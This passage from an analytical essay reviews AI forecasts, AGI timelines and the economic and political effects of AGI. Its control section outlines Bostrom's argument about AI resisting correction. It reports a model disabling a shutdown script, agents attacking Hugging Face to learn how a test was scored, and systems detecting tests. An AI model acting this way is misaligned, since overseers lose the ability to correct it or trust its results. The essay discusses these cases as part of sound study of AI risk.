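Only a handful of people wrote the two scenarios, so forecasts from a larger group are a useful addition. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI, asked people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the 421 answers in 2026. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was hardly typical of the public or even of AI researchers.

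| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking problems (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
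| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about test scores and had a mixed record on real-world impact. The contrast is less sharp when predicted changes are compared with actual changes. The respondents made similar errors on the hacking score and revenue, predicting 57 per cent of the rise in the first and 44 per cent of the rise in the second. They also predicted nearly twice the actual rise in the software repair score. The outlier is public concern, which they expected to rise almost nine times as much as it did.

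Part of the error on revenue came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and closed about 40 per cent of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even these enthusiasts thought likely.

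Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and 30 per cent for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, about the danger of AI persuading people, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Ratings in that category would have been one of the few regular sources of evidence for checking the propaganda forecast.

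Like Kokotajlo, the respondents underestimated how much people would use AI and overestimated how strongly the public would react. The two results are not independent evidence of this pattern, because the respondents and Kokotajlo belong to much the same community, and Lifland helped with both the survey and Epoch AI's review. The question about public concern was also demanding, because a person can worry a good deal about AI and still think that prices or immigration matter more.

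### Friendly graders and short horizons

Nearly everyone who has graded these scenarios either wrote them or admires them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said of Kokotajlo's first essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", before listing several things he got wrong. The graders still reported the main failures, and the AI Futures Project graded itself fairly strictly. But a hostile grader could reasonably have given lower marks to vague forecasts, such as growing excitement. One safeguard is to state in advance what would change a grade, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) did in assessing Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 AI scenario.

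Kokotajlo's essay is also famous partly because its forecasts turned out well. He wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and other people have written scenarios that few readers remember. Measuring how often the method works would require grading every scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce a more accurate scenario of similar detail from that year. The challenge is a fair way to compare his skill with theirs, but it doesn't tell us much about how reliable the method is.

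The forecasts looked at most five years ahead, and most of the graded ones looked three years ahead or less, whereas Daniel Bell was writing about a date 33 years away. Kokotajlo could also try GPT-3 himself, and chatbots already had about ten million active users in China when he wrote. Like the people who wrote about the telephone after 1876, he was starting from a technology that already existed, so his success is better evidence about forecasts of that kind than about forecasts of the effects of a technology nobody has built.

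Both scenarios later describe machines that nobody has built. *AI 2027* depicts AI surpassing people at every task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo stopped his first essay at 2026 because he found the next part difficult to write. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes control from people.

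## What is now forecast for AGI, and what each forecast rests on

Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Much of the current argument about AI is about what would happen after that. People forecast that wages or employment would collapse, that economies would grow many times faster than they ever have, that a few people would gain power over everyone else, or that humans would lose control of the AI. All four forecasts are untested, because nobody has built AGI.

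The best-supported forecast is that workers would receive a smaller share of income, because it holds under very different assumptions about what AGI would cost and who would own it. Forecasts of economic growth and of who would hold power depend heavily on those assumptions. Whether people would stay in control depends mostly on the machines' goals, which are hard to know before anyone has designed the machines.

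### How close AGI is

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. No system can do that yet, but AI has improved very quickly. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the best public models had reached 27 hours on mostly software tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025.

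Experts have underestimated some of this progress. In 2023, AI researchers thought it would take 27 years to reach an even chance that AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is a 4 per cent chance in the first year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

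Mathematics and software are unusually easy to train on because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so success there doesn't show how to build a machine that can do every job. Sarma and colleagues describe a basic disagreement about whether larger versions of present systems would be enough for AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models might match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years.

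The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, said 2047.

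The panel was too cautious about at least one shorter-term question. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Individual forecasters change their minds too. FutureSearch (2026) found that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates for AGI during 2025, then back to earlier ones in 2026. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but a date that moves this often is a poor basis for a twenty-year plan.

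### 2047 or 2116

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. In the first, a system with the capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it widely. In the third, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

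The gaps between these stages can be long. After American factories began using electricity, they took two to four decades to show large gains in productivity. The gaps may be shorter for AI, because companies can deliver software over the internet, and a sufficiently capable system might help people install it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

A large survey seems to illustrate the same distinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report questioning 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour, and the combined answers gave an even chance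 only by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On a literal reading of the questions, the date for occupations should not be 69 years later than the date for tasks.

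Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and for full automation differ. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction, or imagined physical work only when they read about occupations. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Chance is a poor explanation, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the first survey of the series, when respondents put full automation 122 years away.

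A smaller change in wording also made a large difference to the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues gave people a probability and asked for a date, the forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, but when they gave people a date and asked for a probability, it took 34 years to reach 50%.

Answers to questions about what other experts will think can also be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers pointed out that it had made this mistake with one such question. These surveys are good evidence that researchers are very uncertain and that their dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, but weak evidence for any particular year.

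### Wages and jobs

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes one of the clearest arguments about wages. He assumes that people know how to do every kind of work with computing power, and that the amount of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, growing food and doing research, while supplementary work may include live performance and hospitality.

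Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but no employer will pay a person more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. The same ceiling on wages applied to Simon's letter writers. Output keeps growing with compute while this ceiling does not rise, so in the long run workers' share of income falls towards zero. If the world's computers could do 99 times as much work as its people, workers would get at most 1 per cent of income.

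Restrepo argues that workers as a group need not become poorer, because they could in principle carry on producing without AGI. As with the horses, this reasoning fails if the machines need the same scarce land or energy as the workers. Some workers can also lose heavily even if workers' total income rises.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) forecasts that AGI would drive wages to zero and that demand would then collapse because nobody could afford to buy anything. This forecast is much less convincing. The paper gets zero wages by removing human labour from the equation for output, which assumes the conclusion. In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee made the same argument about demand, which overlooks that owners can spend and invest too.

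Many economists object to forecasts of falling wages because past machines have made workers more productive as well as replacing them. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation raises wages if AI complements workers (the paper's main assumption) and lowers them if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would reduce workers' share of income but raise average wages. These are good reasons not to expect lower wages from AI that works alongside people. But AGI in Restrepo's sense could do every job without people, so it is much closer to a perfect substitute.

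*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions whether machines could ever do everything. If even one essential physical task could not be automated, people would still have to do it, and their labour would keep its value. Restrepo assumes that computers could control machines well enough to do physical work too. It is hard to say which task could never be automated, but physical work may well be automated last. Grace's respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a famous mathematical problem, but AI solved such a problem first.

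Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists about a "rapid scenario" in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The average economist gave it a 14 per cent chance. In that scenario, the median economist expected 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 per cent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

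They also expected workers' share of output to fall from 55 per cent to 45 per cent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but pay need not fall. Extending the economists' growth forecasts to 2050 gives American output of $54.7 trillion in that scenario and $43.7 trillion in their ordinary forecast, where labour's share is 50 per cent. Workers would therefore receive about $24.6 trillion in the rapid scenario and $21.9 trillion in the ordinary forecast. Since fewer people would be working in the rapid scenario, average pay per worker would be about 19 per cent higher than in the ordinary forecast. This is a rough calculation from separate medians, and it doesn't show how unequal pay would be.

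The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that wages in exposed industries had not fallen. Exposure alone does not change employment because, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out, a firm must still decide to adopt AI, give it particular tasks and then change its staff.

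### Growth of 30 per cent a year

The argument for very fast growth is that production and research are limited by the number of people, which rises slowly, whereas companies could make more AGI workers by building more computers. Those workers could build still more computers and do research that makes each computer more useful. Economists call the result explosive growth, and a common benchmark is about 30 per cent a year, at which output doubles every two years and eight months. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about a half if AI can broadly replace human labour.

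Many of the lower estimates use the same cost-share calculation that economists applied to atomic power. If, over ten years, AI affects tasks that make up 5 per cent of all costs and makes them 14 per cent cheaper, the gain is 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7 per cent, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu reached almost exactly that figure for the AI he expected companies to adopt soon.

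Electricity's share was only 2 per cent, so this calculation put a low limit on the saving. But labour's share of American output was 55.48 per cent in 2025. If the price of every kind of labour halved, the saving on existing work would be about 28 per cent of income, and if labour became free, it would be 55 per cent. That would be a huge change, though far short of explosive growth.

The limit also means much less when the input is labour in general. Wages are most people's income as well as a cost to employers, so a country does not become richer just because employers pay less. It gains if displaced people do something else of value, or if machines do more work than people did. The 55 per cent is better understood as the most that could move from workers to owners at today's level of output.

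People also make the machines and buildings they work with, and do the research that improves them. If AI increased total labour tenfold, and labour and capital kept their present shares of income, as is commonly assumed, output would rise about 3.6-fold with existing machines and buildings, and tenfold once there were ten times as many of those too. A limit of 55 per cent on the saving in existing work has almost no bearing on this case.

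The best objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that a few tasks may hold up all the others. A drug company that can design a thousand medicines a day still has to wait to see how patients respond to them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who found that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every such "weak link". The paper suggests that the last weak link may be the need for people to check what machines have done.

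A weak link matters less when more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI and growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67. Suppose AI supplies nine-tenths of all work, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts, while the amount of the remaining tenth stays fixed. Output can then rise at most tenfold if the elasticity is 0.5, and about a hundredfold if it is 0.67. Researchers disagree much more widely about the elasticity for research than this range suggests.

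A weak link therefore limits how large the economy can get, but the economy can grow very fast before it reaches that limit. A hundredfold rise over twenty years would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also cites a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode despite weak links if automation advances fast enough.

In Restrepo's model, growth could be extremely fast, though it does not explode. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if machines also do research. The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 per cent a year. But Restrepo's "compute" includes the energy and equipment needed for physical work, and nobody has expanded power stations and factories nearly that fast.

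The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to be growing by 3.5 per cent a year by the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent. The economists mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and the decades firms took to use earlier inventions well. Their answers cannot be compared directly with Restrepo's result, because he assumes machines can do everything, while the rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people.

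The American economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, with no sign of acceleration. This fits the sceptics' view, but almost nobody who forecasts explosive growth expected it to start before AGI.

### Who would hold power

Rulers and employers depend on other people to work, pay taxes and fight. Those people can strike, refuse orders or emigrate, which gives them some influence even in countries where they can't vote. Some forecasters argue that AGI would concentrate power because machines would replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and whoever owned the machines would no longer need their cooperation. This argument assumes that a small group would own most of the machines, that others could not quickly catch up, and that governments would not act before people had lost their influence.

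Restrepo's model supports part of the argument, since in it most income eventually goes to the owners of compute. But it doesn't specify who those owners would be. He mentions treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. A country that did this might have a very low labour share and quite equal incomes.

Economists expect wealth to become more concentrated. In the rapid scenario, the median economist thought the richest tenth of American households would own 80 per cent of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71 per cent in 2023. The share was last that high in 1939, when the United States was a democracy, so that degree of concentration is not enough to give a few people control of a country.

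One objection is that voters outnumber owners and can tax them, as Americans did when they raised taxes on the rich steeply in the 1930s and 1940s. But governments at that time needed millions of workers and soldiers. A government that relied on machines for its army and its tax office would have less reason to listen to voters, and if a company controlled the machines, the government might not be able to make it pay its taxes. This reply is plausible, but it holds only if voters and courts do nothing while the government is becoming dependent on the machines.

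Copying could also keep power dispersed, since Chinese companies that let anyone download their models are only a few months behind the American leaders. However, a copy of the software is of limited use to someone who can't afford to run it, and the machines needed to run AI on a large scale belong to a few firms. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made $448 billion in capital investments in 2025.

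The Pentagon's victory over Anthropic in the appeals court is some evidence that the state is still stronger than the companies that own the best AI. It is not very reassuring for people who fear that a government, rather than a company, would gain too much power.

### Whether people would stay in control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that people might lose control of AGI. Almost any goal is easier for a machine to achieve if it has more money and computing power, and harder if it is switched off. A machine with a goal slightly different from the one its makers wanted would therefore have a reason to gather resources and to stop its makers from correcting it. If it were much more capable than they were, it might succeed.

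For this to happen, engineers would have to build machines that pursue goals over long periods, fail to give them the right goals, and fail to notice the mistake in time. The machines would also need a way to act in the world, which could be as simple as persuading or paying people. The speed of progress matters because slow progress would let engineers learn from smaller failures.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could do most of the valuable work without forming goals of its own. An AI that answered questions very well and did nothing else would be very useful, and Bostrom's argument would hardly apply to it. But customers want systems that finish long jobs without supervision, so companies have strong reasons to build agents. A task that would take a person 27 hours already requires an agent to pursue an aim through many steps and work around obstacles.

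Another objection is that companies would test their systems and correct any that misbehaved. They already do this, and it probably catches most problems. Testing is less reliable if a system can detect the test, because the system may behave differently afterwards.

There have been a few small failures to control AI systems. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to let its computer shut it down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model disabled the shutdown script to continue its task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were, in METR's view, mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. In both cases the systems removed an obstacle to a fairly ordinary goal, as Bostrom's argument predicts. But they did not gain lasting control of anything, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people could stop a more capable system.

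Specialists disagree about the danger. Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 tournament on global risks, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found them equally accurate. Their record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

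### Changing the cost and the owner

A good way to test these forecasts is to change the mechanism they assume and see which conclusions still hold. For example, AGI might be cheap to run and easy to copy, so any firm or government could have as much as it wanted, or it might need enormous data centres that only a few companies or states could afford.

| Forecast | Cheap and widely copied | Costly and held by a few |
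|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income falls | Yes, probably quickly | Yes, but gradually |
| Wages fall | Possible, especially if machines need scarce land or energy | Unlikely at first |
| Very fast growth | Likely until some task holds it back | Unlikely until costs fall |
| A few people gain power | Less likely, unless they own something else that is scarce | Likely |
| People lose control of AI | More systems that could fail, and nobody able to recall them all | Fewer systems to watch, but each failure matters more |

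The most robust conclusion is that workers' share of income will fall. In Restrepo's model, this happens whether compute is scarce or plentiful, as long as compute keeps growing and machines can do all the bottleneck work. If either assumption fails, the conclusion might not hold.

AGI's effect on wages depends heavily on its cost. The Forecasting Research Institute would count a system as AGI even if it cost five times as much as the people it replaced. Few employers would buy it at that price, and wages could rise to five times their present level before the system became cheaper than people. If its cost then halved every year, it would cost as much as people do now in a little over two years. Two people could therefore agree on the year AGI will arrive, and both be right about what it can do, but disagree about whether it will cause mass redundancies that year.

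Restrepo draws a similar contrast between scarce and plentiful compute. When compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once they can afford to, so workers have time to move and total wages rise steadily. When compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and the people who did it can suffer a sudden loss. Retraining policies would make more sense when compute is scarce.

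The forecast about power depends on the mechanism more than the other forecasts do. If AGI were cheap and everyone had it, owning an AI company might not be worth much. Income would go to whoever owned the things that remained scarce, perhaps land, mines or power stations, and those owners might be few or many. At present the software is widely copied but ownership of the computers is concentrated, so neither column describes the situation well.

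Changing the cost does not settle whether people would keep control. Both columns contain dangers because Bostrom's argument depends on the machines' goals, which cannot be inferred from their price. Someone might fear careless users if the system were cheap, or that its few owners would race each other and skip safety tests if it were expensive.

### What the sceptics get right

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AGI would transform society is mostly about history and philosophy, and that technical knowledge can't settle it. People who expect a transformation tend to believe that technological progress as a whole accelerates, even when individual technologies level off. Sceptics may doubt this, or doubt that intelligence can exist outside a living body. Fisher and Severini think people who call the transformation inevitable carry a heavy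 burden of proof.

The history of such forecasts gives good reasons for caution. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams worked out how fast coal production was doubling and extended the curve to human thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge declared that machines more intelligent than people were inevitable, and that how they arrived was "not important". Varying the mechanism suggests that it does matter, at least for predicting what would happen to wages or power.

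Sarma and colleagues also mention that, in a fairly small set of old predictions, forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing. The expert panel's date of 2050 is 24 years away, within that range.

The survey of economists supports Fisher and Severini's view that technical expertise is not enough. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in forecasts of American growth in 2030, while disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16 per cent may reflect different interpretations of the scenarios, but the gap is very large. A conditional forecast, which assumes that the capability will arrive, therefore removes very little of the disagreement.

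The sceptics' case is weaker where it relies on claims that AI cannot do particular things. In 2023, many people would have given a famous mathematical proof as an example of something AI could not produce. Nordmann was right that people often forget to ask whether a technology is likely, but companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on developing AGI, and their progress is easy to measure. Preparing for AGI in 2026 is much more reasonable than preparing for molecular assemblers was in 1986.

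Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in a coming transformation makes companies and countries compete to achieve it first. A government that doubts AGI is possible may still pay for a programme to build it, because it can't be sure its rivals share its doubts.
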